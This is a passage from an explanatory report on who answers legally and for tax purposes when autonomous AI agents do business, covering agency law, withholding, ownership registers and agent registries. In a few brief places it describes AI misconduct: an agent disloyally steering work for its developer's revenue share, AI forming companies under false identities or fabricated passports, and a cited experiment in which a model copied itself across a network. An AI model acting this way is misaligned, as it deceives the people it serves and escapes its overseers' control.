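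A federal court in California has accepted a similar idea, at least for the early stages of a case. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that employers rejected him for more than 100 jobs after Workday's software screened his applications, and that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only supplied a tool to employers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. If Mobley's allegations were true, the employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting applicants. Federal discrimination law also covers an employer's agents, so Workday could be liable directly. Lin rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Neither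 ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

The ruling avoids the objection about legal capacity, because the agent is a company with assets and lawyers. It also shows that a vendor's product can do enough of a customer's work to make the vendor the customer's agent. But the statutes that Mobley relies on expressly mention agents, and the ruling does not decide who answers for a bad purchase or a faulty translation. The theory fits best when a company runs the software as a service. A developer that sells Dana a program and then has nothing more to do with it looks much less like her agent.

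### If less control means less liability

An employer answers for an employee's wrongs because the employer controls how the employee works. Someone who hires an independent contractor, such as a plumber with her own business, usually does not answer for the contractor's carelessness. If courts applied this distinction to AI agents, operators would have an incentive to supervise them less. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who warns that operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate."

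The problem arises mostly with wrongs such as negligence. In contract law, looser supervision tends to increase what a principal owes, because a vague instruction gives the agent wider authority. Someone who tells an agent to "make $1 million" will have trouble arguing that a particular purchase was unauthorized.

Under the Restatement, an employer needs only the *right* to control how an employee works, so an operator who could have changed the settings or shut the agent down cannot use a lack of supervision as a defense. This rule covers operators who neglect their agents, but an operator could also give up the right to control them. DeMott describes a sponsor that paid $8,000 toward a website under an agreement that gave it no control over what the site published. The court held that the site's operator was not the sponsor's agent. An AI operator could try something similar by releasing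 an agent that nobody can switch off. People offended by the website could at least sue the person who ran it, but people harmed by the AI agent might have no one to sue besides its operator.

The rule on careless supervision covers some of that gap, since releasing an agent that nobody can stop may be careless. But the victim has to prove what a careful operator would have done and that the harm was foreseeable. Kolt questions whether a foreseeability requirement suits agents whose behavior is hard to predict. An operator who studies the agent's failures may find it harder to deny that a loss was foreseeable, which gives operators a reason not to study those failures.

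In *A Theory of Agency Law*, Dalley offers a reason to ignore the degree of control. Dalley argues that principals who choose to act through others should bear the costs of that choice as well as enjoy its benefits, and should never escape liability by using an agent. An operator who profits from an unsupervised AI agent has made such a choice. But Dalley, too, limits the principal's responsibility to foreseeable consequences.

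Kolt proposes allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. A developer that can retrain a model would bear more of the loss than a customer who can only type instructions. Courts would also consider each party's access to information, such as safety test results. If they counted only the information a company actually had, the company could reduce its liability by not running the tests, which is the control problem again. The approach works only if courts also count what the company could easily have found out. Considering resources has a similar weakness, because it favors operators who keep little money within courts' reach.

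The simplest fix is to base liability on the decision to deploy the agent, and to treat control as evidence of fault at most. Ayres and Balkin's principle comes close to this where an AI agent has replaced a human one, because the operator keeps the duty an employer would have had. It gives less guidance for work that no employee ever did, such as buying data thousands of times an hour. Cheong and colleagues would add strict liability for certain kinds of harm and presumptions against whichever party holds the evidence. Courts would then use very little of agency law's own test.

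### Dana as a principal

Under the current Restatement, Dana's AI agent is her instrument, and agency law adds little to the electronic-transactions statutes. If an Ohio court treated the software as her agent, the contract would probably still bind her, because she told the software to sell translations and a reasonable manager with those instructions would have accepted the client's job.

If Dana had told the agent to refuse legal documents, it would have had no actual authority. Apparent authority would also be doubtful, because the client may never have heard of Dana and may have believed the translator was an independent professional. But under the Restatement's rule for hidden principals, Dana could not rely on a private instruction that gave her agent less authority than the client would reasonably have expected if it had known about her. A translator normally has authority to translate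 contracts, so she would lose this argument too.

If Dana had read the job record and kept the fee, she would probably have ratified the deal. Since she reviews nothing, the client would have trouble proving that she knew enough to ratify it. The client doesn't need that proof here because of the hidden-principal rule, but in a more unusual transaction, such as a bulk order for railcars, Dana could be better off for not having looked.

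Dana's loose supervision would count against her if the client sued for negligence, but it might help her under the ordinary test for vicarious liability. The client would do better still if the court accepted that Dana owes whatever she would have owed if Ben had been doing the job, since an employer is liable for a careless translation that an employee makes in the course of work.

The agent that Dana's agent hired causes more trouble. Ben would have needed Dana's permission to appoint a subagent, and he would have been responsible to her for that person's work. The AI agent can't take on that responsibility, so Dana has no intermediary who answers to her for the work of a translator she doesn't know. Suppose the AI agent chose that translator because its developer had a revenue-sharing deal with the translator's operator. A human agent who did that would have to answer to Dana for disloyalty.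 With the AI agent, she would probably have to rely on her contract with the developer, and *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that providers often use their terms of service to cap liability and require arbitration.

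## The view that whoever handles the payment should collect and answer

A tax office in Washington has little hope of collecting from an investor in Zurich who owns shares in an Ohio company. But the company is easy to find and holds the dividend before the investor does, so the law makes it deduct the tax and send it in. The company is then a withholding agent, meaning a person or business that controls a payment, must deduct tax from it, and is liable for the tax if it doesn't. The term is unrelated to AI agents, and a withholding agent need not be anyone's legal agent.

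Some tax specialists and technologists want to handle the earnings of AI agents in a similar way. Under the tool view and agency law, a court can work out what Dana owes once somebody has found her. With withholding, the state first takes its share from a known payer, and Dana has to come forward to claim a refund if she thinks it took too much.

### What American payers have to do

Sections 1441 and 1442 of the US tax code require anyone who pays certain kinds of US-source income to a foreign individual, partnership or company to withhold 30%. The rule covers interest, dividends, rents, royalties and pay for services, but generally not the price of goods. A tax treaty often lowers the rate. After the treaty with Hungary lapsed, payers had to go back to the full 30% from January 2024, according to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in *Publication 515* (2026).

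Section 1461, headed *Liability for withheld tax* in the U.S. Code, makes a payer liable for tax it should have withheld. If the payer did withhold the tax, the payee cannot sue it for that amount.

Payers identify payees by collecting forms. An American payee provides a name and taxpayer number on Form W-9, signed under penalties of perjury. A foreign payee signs one of the W-8 forms, which generally expire after three years, according to The Tax Adviser's *Unlocking efficiency and reducing risk*. The Treasury regulation *Requirement for the deduction and withholding of tax on payments to foreign persons* sets out which documents a payer may rely on.

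If there is no form, the payer must rely on a set of presumptions. An undocumented payee is generally treated as American unless there is a sign that it is foreign, such as a mailing address abroad. According to an old summary of the rules, FindLaw's *IRS Issues Extensive Amendments to the Section 1441 Withholding Regulations*, a payee whose name does not show what kind of person or entity it is counts as a partnership. A bare wallet address might therefore be treated as a partnership for tax purposes, even if Dana is the only person behind it.

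A payer must currently withhold 24% of payments to a payee who counts as American and has given no taxpayer number. This backup withholding applies only to payments the payer would have to report to the IRS, a limit that matters a great deal for AI agents.

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010 (FATCA) uses withholding mainly to get information. Congress wanted foreign banks to report the accounts of their American customers. It could not order a bank in Zurich to do so, but it could require tax to be withheld from the bank's income from the United States. A foreign bank that refuses to report loses 30% of its US-source interest and dividends, and section 1474 makes whoever pays the bank liable for tax they should have withheld. Most banks chose to report, and more than 100 governments have made agreements with the United States to help them do it.

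Under another part of FATCA, foreign companies that are not banks must name their substantial American owners, or certify that they have none, to avoid the 30% deduction. This may be the closest existing model for AI agents, since a company gets its full payment only if it discloses who owns it. The threat of a deduction works because few large banks or companies can do without American income, but an AI agent that earns small sums from other AI agents has less to lose.

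### A $10,000 payment to Dana's agent

Suppose a US marketplace buys translations for its own website and pays Dana's agent $10,000 over a year, in stablecoins sent to the agent's wallet. The marketplace has no owner form on file. Thomson Reuters' *Stablecoin payroll gains momentum but IRS rules pose compliance challenges* explains that businesses have the same reporting duties whether they pay contractors in crypto or in cash, so the stablecoins make no difference. The amount the marketplace must deduct depends on what it knows about the payee.

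| What the marketplace knows | Tax withheld | Paid to the wallet |
|---|---|---|
| No form, and nothing suggests the payee is foreign | $2,400 | $7,600 |
| No form, signs that the payee is foreign, and the income may be US-source | $3,000 | $7,000 |
| Valid papers show that the payee is foreign and did the work abroad | $0 | $10,000 |
| Dana has signed a W-9 | $0 | $10,000 |

Without a form, the marketplace normally has to withhold the $2,400, which Dana can claim as a credit when she files her tax return. If the marketplace pays the full $10,000 instead, it owes the IRS $2,400 of its own money and has only a wallet address from which to recover it. Since a W-9 takes a few minutes to fill in, a sensible marketplace would refuse to pay any agent whose owner has not supplied one.

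The $3,000 deduction could also be taken from Dana by mistake, for example if her agent gave a hosting company's foreign address. A marketplace that follows the presumptions correctly is safe even if they turn out to be wrong, so Dana would have to prove she is American and ask for the money back.

Many marketplaces only pass customers' money on to sellers, and a different reporting rule applies to them. Its threshold is $20,000 and 200 transactions a year, which Congress restored in 2025 and also applied to backup withholding. Dana's $10,000 falls below that threshold, so such a marketplace withholds nothing and sends the IRS no report. A business that buys services directly must report once it has paid a contractor $2,000 in a year. A marketplace could therefore withhold $2,400 of the same $10,000 or nothing, depending on whether it is the customer.

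A foreign marketplace might not withhold anything either. The backup withholding regulation, reproduced on CustomsMobile, exempts certain payments made and received outside the United States unless the payer actually knows that the payee is American.

The source of the income is harder to settle. US law treats pay for services as coming from the place where the work is done, so a translator working in Lisbon has foreign-source income even if the client is in Ohio. With an AI agent, the operator may live in Lisbon while the model runs in Virginia, the provider may shift the work to Ireland at busy times, and the agent may hand half the job to another agent in an unknown location. The tax code does not specify which of these places counts.

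In January 2025 the Treasury proposed a rule for cloud services that would divide a seller's income according to the location of its staff, its equipment and its spending on intellectual property. It is unclear whether a translation by an AI agent would count as a cloud service. Even if it did, the marketplace would not know those facts about the seller. A payer that cannot determine the source of income generally has to withhold 30% of any amount that might be US income, so many foreign owners of AI agents could have $3,000 of every $10,000 withheld until they proved where the work took place. Dana does not have this problem, because the United States taxes its residents on income from anywhere.

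### Compliance with and without withholding

The best evidence that withholding works comes from the IRS's estimates of the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) puts the gap at $696 billion, or 15% of the tax due. People misreport about 1% of income when the payer reports it to the IRS and withholds tax, as employers do with wages, and 6% when the payer reports it but does not withhold. For income with little or no reporting, such as the profits of people who run their own businesses, the rate is 55%, and this income accounts for $179 billion of the gap. Dana's earnings would be in this last group unless her clients reported them.

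The figures support reporting more strongly than they support withholding. Reporting is associated with a drop in misreporting from 55% to 6%, and withholding with a further drop of only five points. The groups also differ in other ways. An employee has few chances to cheat on a salary, while a business owner can exaggerate expenses even if clients report every payment. Reporting all of Dana's sales would probably not bring misreporting by people like her down to 6%.

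But a report is useful only if it names the payee. If the marketplace reports that a wallet received $10,000, the IRS still does not know who should have declared it. Withholding collects some tax even from an unidentified payee and gives that person a reason to send in a form. The IRS averages do not measure this advantage of withholding, because almost everyone in the groups with good compliance has already given the payer a name.

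The estimates are also based on old audits, covering tax returns for 2014 to 2016, and the IRS says it lacks the data to represent digital assets fully. An update was due in fall 2025, but Barry Johnson, who used to run the IRS's data office, reports in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that it is late. The 2022 figures were still the latest in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026).

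In 2026, Congress's new threshold for reporting a business's payments to a contractor took effect, rising from $600 a year to $2,000. A client that buys $1,900 of translations from Dana's agent no longer has to report them, so it has no duty to withhold anything if it doesn't know who she is.

### Platforms that already collect sales tax

Sales taxes offer a closer precedent. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the US Supreme Court let states require out-of-state sellers to collect their sales taxes. Collecting from thousands of small online sellers would have been slow, so every state with a sales tax now puts the duty on "marketplace facilitators," such as Amazon. In Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Goes Shopping, Creates Tax Challenges* (2026), Aleksandra Bal, who leads work on tax technology at the payment company Stripe, writes that most of these laws apply to a platform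 that gives sellers a place to offer goods or services and handles the buyer's payment, directly or indirectly. The duty usually begins at around $100,000 in annual sales or 200 transactions in a state.

European Union law treats some platforms as the seller for value-added tax (VAT), as if the platform had bought the product from the merchant and resold it to the customer. The platform then owes the VAT on the final sale. The rule covers imported parcels worth €150 or less, goods of any value that a seller from outside the EU supplies to an EU consumer through a platform, and electronically supplied services.

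Bal thinks both sets of rules can reach the company that provides an AI shopping agent. If the customer pays inside the agent's app and the app sends the order to the shop, the provider is probably a marketplace facilitator in many states and the deemed seller in Europe. If the agent only directs the customer to the shop's own checkout, the shop probably remains the seller. Calling the product a personal assistant makes no difference. A company that only processes payments is not the deemed seller in Europe, so the EU rule would not apply to an ordinary card processor.

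This reading seems plausible, though a provider could object that a shop has not offered its goods on a platform it has never dealt with. For now, most orders by AI agents probably fall outside these rules because, as Forter's count showed, they usually go through the shop's own web pages. There the shop charges the customer and collects the tax as usual, so no tax is lost.

The European rule on electronic services covers services delivered over the internet with minimal human involvement. A human translator who emails a finished document does not provide such a service, but an AI agent that translates by itself probably does. If Dana's agent sold a translation to a French consumer through a marketplace, the marketplace might therefore owe VAT as though it had sold the translation itself.

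Income tax is harder for a platform to collect than sales tax. A platform can work out the sales tax from the price, but it doesn't know what the seller spent. Suppose Dana's agent receives $10,000 and owes other agents $9,000 for their help. Her profit is $1,000. Backup withholding takes $2,400, which leaves the agent with $7,600 to pay $9,000 of bills. Dana has to wait for her tax return to get the excess back, and a business with thin margins could fail while it waited. Wage withholding causes less trouble because employees have few costs to deduct.

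### Who could hold the duty

Where marketplaces exist, they are the best candidates to collect and answer. They see the price, move the money and can refuse to deal with a seller who won't sign a form. In card payments, the merchant's bank is better placed than a network such as Visa, because it opens the merchant's account and already reports card receipts to the IRS. Neither marketplaces nor merchants' banks help much when one program pays another in stablecoins.

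The companies that issue stablecoins are appealing as tax collectors because there are so few of them, but *SoK: Stablecoins in Retail Payments* (2026) explains that they create and redeem tokens without approving the payments people make in between. A token may pass through hundreds of wallets before anyone redeems it, and the issuer doesn't know which transfers were income. Crypto exchanges, where most people turn stablecoins into ordinary money, know their customers better. Under a reporting framework from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, intermediaries must also record what their customers send to wallets that no company controls and keep the records for five years, according to the *Tax Policy Handbook for Crypto Assets* (2024). These records help tax offices trace money, but the framework does not make anyone withhold tax.

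The company that hosts the agents could also be the one to collect and answer. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) concludes, under the definition it uses for crypto service providers, that the infrastructure operator rather than the individual agent has to identify customers and check for money laundering. An operator that knows its customers could also deduct tax from what their agents earn.

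Software could do some of the work. *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (2026) describes a system in which the buyer signs a payment and a "compliance agent" submits it to a blockchain program that checks it against the rules. If a document is missing, the parties can settle in stages and finish once it arrives. A marketplace could use a similar system to pay 76% of Dana's fee at once and the rest when she files a W-9. The law would have to change first, because a payer today must send the 24% to the IRS and cannot hold it until the form arrives.

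Sovereign OS (2026), a software project, goes further and proposes to withhold tax from AI agents' earnings automatically, at the rate of the country the owner declares. Owners would have an incentive to declare a country with low taxes. Someone who signs a false W-9 at least risks prosecution.

Others would put the duty on companies that sell computing power, because almost every AI agent needs it and a handful of large firms supply most of it. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI companies use to measure and bill the use of their models. At a 10% rate, an AI company would owe ten cents on each dollar it charged. The cloud provider that runs the model would check the company's count with outside tests, fall back on a rate based on average use if the tests failed, and inspect the system as a last resort. Faivre and Cen (2026),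 in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, likewise distinguish who owes the tax from who sends it in, and suggest that data-center operators or model providers could collect it from users.

These are taxes on using AI, so they would not collect the income tax that Dana owes. Her cloud provider knows how many tokens her agent consumed but not what it earned. Irwin and colleagues would also exempt businesses that use AI to produce something else, which seems to include Dana's. They list models that people run on their own machines as an unsolved problem, and people who want to hide an agent's income would have good reason to use such models. A tax on AI use might still recover some revenue from agents whose owners nobody can identify, if it applied to business use too.

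Two other proposals would leave the payer out. Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, would charge the registered owner of each large AI system, which requires a reliable register. Avi-Yonah and colleagues (2025), in *Taxation of Autonomous AI*, propose a separate tax on autonomous AI for the countries where its users are.

### Payments with nobody in the middle

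AI agents can also pay each other directly, from wallet to wallet. The American duty still falls on the payer, even when no company stands in between. If an Ohio manufacturer's agent buys $10,000 of translations from Dana's agent, the manufacturer has to withhold tax or collect a form, just as the marketplace did.

The duty fails when the payer is hidden too. It also fails when the payer is a consumer, because the reporting rules cover payments made in the course of business. Very small payments are missed as well. The x402 payments that Ling and colleagues counted averaged about 32 cents, so a buyer would have to make more than 6,000 of them to one seller in a year to reach the $2,000 threshold.

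Regulators have tried to deal with hidden payers by holding service operators responsible. In 2019 the US Treasury's financial-crimes unit classed mixers, services that disguise where crypto came from, as money transmitters. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) traces the American prosecution of a developer of the Tornado Cash mixer to that decision. But it is unclear whom regulators could hold responsible this way if no human directs an agent's transactions. Some owners might arrange that on purpose, and *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) warns of people who renounce an agent but keep benefiting from its services tax-free. Exchanges would not catch an agent that spent all its stablecoins on computing power instead of converting them into dollars.

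The United States tried to extend tax reporting to decentralized finance, or DeFi, and gave up. In DeFi, people trade crypto through programs on a blockchain, and no company holds their money. In December 2024 the Treasury issued a rule that would have made the businesses behind DeFi trading websites report their customers' sales, starting with those made in 2027. It reasoned that these businesses serve customers and can find out who they are. The industry replied that these websites only help users send instructions to the blockchain, and that the businesses would have to collect names and taxpayer numbers they had never needed.

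Congress repealed the rule with votes from both parties, and President Trump signed the repeal in April 2025. The law Congress used, the Congressional Review Act, also bars the Treasury from issuing a substantially similar rule unless Congress authorizes it. Exchanges that hold customers' crypto still have to report sales on a new form, 1099-DA.

The repealed rule covered trades in crypto, not payments for services, so it would not have applied to the sale of a translation. A duty on the firms that post x402 payments to the blockchain might therefore be different enough to be legal. The industry would still fight it with the same argument, because many of those firms never hold the money either. That argument is stronger against withholding than against reporting, since a business cannot deduct tax from money it doesn't control.

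### Dana as a payer

Dana is also a payer. Suppose her agent paid $5,000 that year to the unidentified agent that helped with the contract. Dana runs a business, the sum is above the threshold, and she has no form from the payee. Unless she can show that the payee was foreign and worked abroad, she should probably have withheld 24%, or $1,200. She would then owe the IRS that money, even though her agent already paid the other agent the full $5,000.

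Large companies employ people to prevent this and still struggle. The Tax Adviser describes withholding departments that rely heavily on spreadsheets and paper forms, and predicts that AI will take over much of the checking, including matching names to taxpayer numbers and applying the presumptions. Dana's agent could ask every agent it hires for an owner form and refuse to pay without one. This would be easy if the practice were common, but if few agents had a form to give, hers would have trouble hiring anyone. An error in her agent's software would also affect every payment the agent made.

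Higher thresholds spare small payers the trouble, but they leave more income unreported. An owner can stay under a threshold by spreading the income over many wallets, which the payer can't easily trace to the same person. People have also defrauded withholding systems by claiming refunds of tax that nobody had paid.

### What the client gets

None of the withheld money goes to the client who lost $300,000. Section 7501 of the tax code, headed *Liability for taxes withheld or collected*, treats it as a fund held in trust for the United States. Withholding could leave the client worse off. If payers had withheld 24% of the $50,000 that Dana's agent earned, its wallet would have held $58,000 instead of $70,000. Dana would have owed tax anyway, but without withholding the client might have reached the money before the IRS did.

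The forms could help the client more than the money could. If the agent sold its translation through a marketplace that held Dana's W-9, the client could ask a court to make the marketplace disclose her name, which the client would need to sue her.

Making the intermediary pay for the loss itself would be a much bigger step, and tax law gives little support for it. The EU rule makes a platform the seller for VAT only, so it does not make the platform answer for a bad translation. Credit card law comes closer to doing that. An American consumer in a dispute with a merchant can raise some of the same claims against the card issuer, but only up to what the consumer still owes on the purchase. With that kind of protection, Dana's client might avoid paying about $2,000 for the translation but would still lose the $300,000.

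## The view that every agent should have a named human on file

A tax form helps Dana's client only if some payer asked her for one, and many payers don't have to ask. Supporters of registration want a person's name on record before an agent does any business, so that anyone the agent harms can trace it to that person, as police trace a car by its license plate. Governments have for years had rules meant to identify owners who hide behind chains of companies. The plans for AI agents build on those rules, which AI is already making harder to apply.

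### Who counts as a company's owner

One company often owns shares in another, which owns shares in a third. The beneficial owner is the human who ultimately owns or controls a company, even if its documents name someone else. Most countries take their definition from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. A person can qualify through a controlling share or through control by other means, according to the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against financial secrecy.

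An official or bank applying the standard first looks at who owns the shares. Each country sets its own threshold, commonly 25%, which is the highest the FATF allows. When companies own other companies, the usual method is to multiply the holdings along the chain. If Maria owns half of company B, and B owns 60% of company C, she holds 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of C and is one of its beneficial owners. If she owned 40% of B, she would hold only 24% of C and fall below the 25% threshold.

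Maria could still count if she controlled C in another way, such as through a right to appoint most of its directors. If five partners each hold 20% and have no such rights, nobody qualifies under either test. The standard then falls back on the senior managing official, usually the chief executive, who may own no share of the company.

Suppose the five partners let an AI agent manage the company, setting prices, signing contracts and paying bills. They could no longer truthfully fill in a form that requires the senior manager's name and date of birth. If the law requires a human director, the partners will probably enter whoever agreed to hold that post, and the register will look complete even though that person made none of the decisions. The AI manager is a problem here only because the shares are evenly spread. If one partner held 30%, the ownership test would identify that partner no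 matter who or what ran the company.

Banks must apply the same tests before opening an account for a company. They must identify its beneficial owners and take reasonable steps to confirm who they are. A bank has more leverage than a registry office because a company that won't answer gets no account. But the checks work only if the documents are real and the customer needs a bank. In ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), Andres Knobel, who leads the Tax Justice Network's research on beneficial ownership, warns that an AI agent dealing with a bank online could submit a fabricated passport. An agent that keeps its money in its own crypto wallet doesn't have to go through a bank's checks.

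### Counting whoever benefits

The Tax Justice Network describes four ways AI might be involved in a company:

- A person uses AI to invent a false identity and registers a company under it. This is close to hiring a nominee, a person named on paper who acts for someone undisclosed.
- A person has AI register companies automatically, choosing each one's name and country, much as dealers have long formed "shelf companies" to sell later.
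- A person registers a company and leaves every decision to an AI.
- An AI both registers the company and runs it.

A human is still in control in the first two cases, so the definition of a beneficial owner still works, even if officials find the owner harder to trace. A person can also stay in control despite a good deal of automation. If a founder programs a company to buy gold below one price and sell it above another, the founder's choices still determine what it does.

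The network sees a difficulty when the AI acts in ways that even its developers cannot predict. It argues that a founder with no technical background, who only paid for the AI's services, has no actual influence over the company's decisions. That seems to go too far. The founder owns the shares and can usually shut the system down, replace it or dissolve the company, which gives her control even if she never uses those powers.

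The definition fails when no human owns the company or can stop the software. Someone might ask an openly available AI model to make money, and the AI might decide to form a company, perhaps under a false identity. Knobel imagines an even more innocent case, in which someone asks an agent to design the most appealing shoe, and it sets up a company and sells the shoes to find out whether people like them.

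The Tax Justice Network would therefore count anyone who benefits from a company as a beneficial owner, alongside those who own or control it. Colombia's definition already includes benefits such as the right to receive dividends. Besides a passport, registers would have to collect information such as the company's assets, bank accounts and payments. The network adds that a person who benefits could also be liable for harm the company causes, so that a victim would always have at least one human to pursue.

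This would catch people who renounce an agent on paper while still living off its income. But the proposal covers "any human who is in some way benefitting," which could include a customer who got a cheap translation or a shareholder in the firm that rents the agent its servers. A workable rule would probably have to cover only people who receive money or services without paying a fair price. Even that rule would cover nobody if an agent spends all its income on keeping itself running.

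Knobel's blunter remedy is to require every company to have at least one human who has proved in person that they exist and who would be liable if no other human was involved. That person might have to live in the country and show up at a police station or bank, and a licensed professional, who has "something to lose," might have to vouch for them. The check would apply again whenever the company changed owners, since an AI agent could otherwise buy a shelf company. Knobel would also suspend online company formation until officials can tell real videos from fake ones. That would be a big step back for Europe, where EU law requires countries to offer online formation for private limited companies and a founder in Estonia can finish in under two hours.

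### Identifiers and registers for AI agents

A company is created by filing papers with the state, so the state can ask for a name at that point. Anyone can start an AI agent without filing anything and copy it in seconds, so a plan to register agents needs some other point at which to ask for a name.

In 2024 Alan Chan, an AI governance researcher, and several co-authors proposed giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. The company deploying the system would issue the identifier, and anyone dealing with the system could use it to look up, for example, the system's safety certifications and whom to contact if it malfunctions. They relied mainly on demand from businesses and users to spread the practice, so an agent without an identifier would lose only the customers who insisted on one. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that such an identifier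 shows that an AI agent took part in an activity, but not necessarily who answers for it.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design that does record who answers for an agent. The design came out of an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. Each agent would register with a third-party registry, which would record its principal and issue an identifier that reveals little by itself. Someone the agent harmed could take the identifier to the registry and ask who was behind it, as with a license plate. The identifiers are "pairwise," which in digital identity systems usually means that each business sees a different one. This would keep two shops from pooling what they know about a customer, but also from warning each other about a bad agent.

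The registry would also record the AI model the agent runs on, the tests it has been through, its principal and the limits of its authority. Each business would decide how much to check. It might ignore identity for a small sale, confirm that an identifier exists for a larger one, and ask for the principal's name before a big transfer. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive details and release them only through legal process after the agent had caused harm. The plan uses existing technical standards and requires no new law, so the only consequence for an unregistered agent would be that some businesses might turn it away.

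*Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, would make registration a condition of doing business, as it already is for companies and for ships on international voyages. Every AI agent that does anything consequential would need an entry linking it to a legal person. The best time to make the entry is when the agent is created, because it can then record who created the agent and what authority that person gave it. A government would run the register or accredit an independent body to run it, and no company that operates AI agents could be in charge. The register could leave out names and the content of transactions. Only the parties to a transaction would see the detailed log of what the agent did.

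Under this plan, businesses that check registration would refuse to sell computing power to an unregistered agent, process its payments or buy its work. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that this matters most for agents that copy themselves. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which an openly available model spread to every machine in an eight-machine network in four of five trials, although the researchers had made breaking in trivially easy. Registration would not stop such a program from hijacking a computer, but it would make it harder for the program to earn or spend money. The effect depends on how many businesses take part, since the program could still trade with the rest.

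Kevin Werbach, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes rewarding owners for registering their agents. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, a basic entry would make the agent visible to the legal system, and a standard entry would also give its deployer legal protections. A full entry would require a surety bond, a guarantee that pays out if the deployer does not. Werbach's plan is the only one of these that sets money aside for victims.

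The European Union's AI Act has a narrower requirement. Providers of certain high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must register themselves and their systems in a database before putting the systems on the market. Most agents that shop or trade probably fall outside this requirement.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

All these plans depend on agents disclosing what they are, and no American court has yet decided whether a shopping agent must do so. The leading case concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, which has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to go next.

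Amazon told Perplexity that it did not want such agents in its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string" that would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant. This string is a line of text that identifies visiting software to a website. In an October 31, 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of "intentionally evading" identification, and it sued a few days later.

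In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems, ruling that a customer's permission to log in does not extend to the customer's agent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" of violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and of its California equivalent. The appeals court put the ruling on hold and, on August 4, threw it out.

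The appeals court reasoned that the federal law punishes "whoever" gains access to a computer without authorization, and that "whoever" means a person. In its view, the user gains access to Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The California claim failed for the same reason. In this case, the tool view benefited the developer.

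The court kept its ruling narrow, stating that it did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what the assistant does. Ropes & Gray adds that an agent that contacts a shop directly from its developer's servers might be treated differently. Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service, which its customers accept. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves Perplexity's users. If they are the ones gaining access, Amazon might have claims against its own customers.

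On September 10 the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. A day earlier Amazon had started blocking Meta's Muse, complaining that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and seems to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords.

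In the dispute over Comet, Amazon wanted to identify the software in order to refuse it. Amazon already had the names, addresses and payment cards of the people Comet was shopping for, and a user-agent string would not have added to that information. As long as shops identify agents in order to refuse them, developers have a good reason to keep their agents anonymous.

### What a US Senate bill would require

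S. 5051, a bill from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, would give developers a reason to identify their agents. It would require large online platforms to admit users' agents on the same terms as the users themselves, and in return the companies that provide the agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) calls the result an FTC registry for trusted AI agents.

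The June discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) covers platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month. Every provider of agents would have to register, as would anyone who runs an agent only for their own use. The FTC could let providers vouch for themselves when they register, and it or an approved certifier would have to evaluate each registration within 180 days. The FTC would decide most of what a registration must contain. The draft directs the government's technical standards institute to find or write standards that would let platforms verify an agent's registration automatically.

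A platform could refuse any agent whose provider had not registered. The FTC could deregister a provider whose agents broke their duties, which include not benefiting at the user's expense and keeping records that the user can see. An agent would need the user's express permission to pass its authority to another company's agent.

The name on file would usually be the provider's. That suits Amazon, which already knows its customers, but it would not tell a stranger which user had sent an agent. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill as introduced does not cover agents that work through the user's own browser, as Comet does. The bill also does not specify when an agent can bind its user or who bears the loss when a registered agent acts without authority.

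According to the U.S. Senate's record, Warner introduced the bill on July 21, 2026, as its only sponsor, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Davis Wright Tremaine expected the committee to change it. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Warner will have to reintroduce it.

### Privacy, cost and evasion

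A register that links people to their agents could reveal what those people buy, whom they pay and what they ask a medical agent. Pseudonyms and neutral record-keepers work well for ordinary sales, since a shop that has been paid rarely needs the buyer's name. They are less helpful to victims, because someone who lost $500 would have to persuade a registry, possibly in another country, to release a name, and a court order could easily cost more than the loss.

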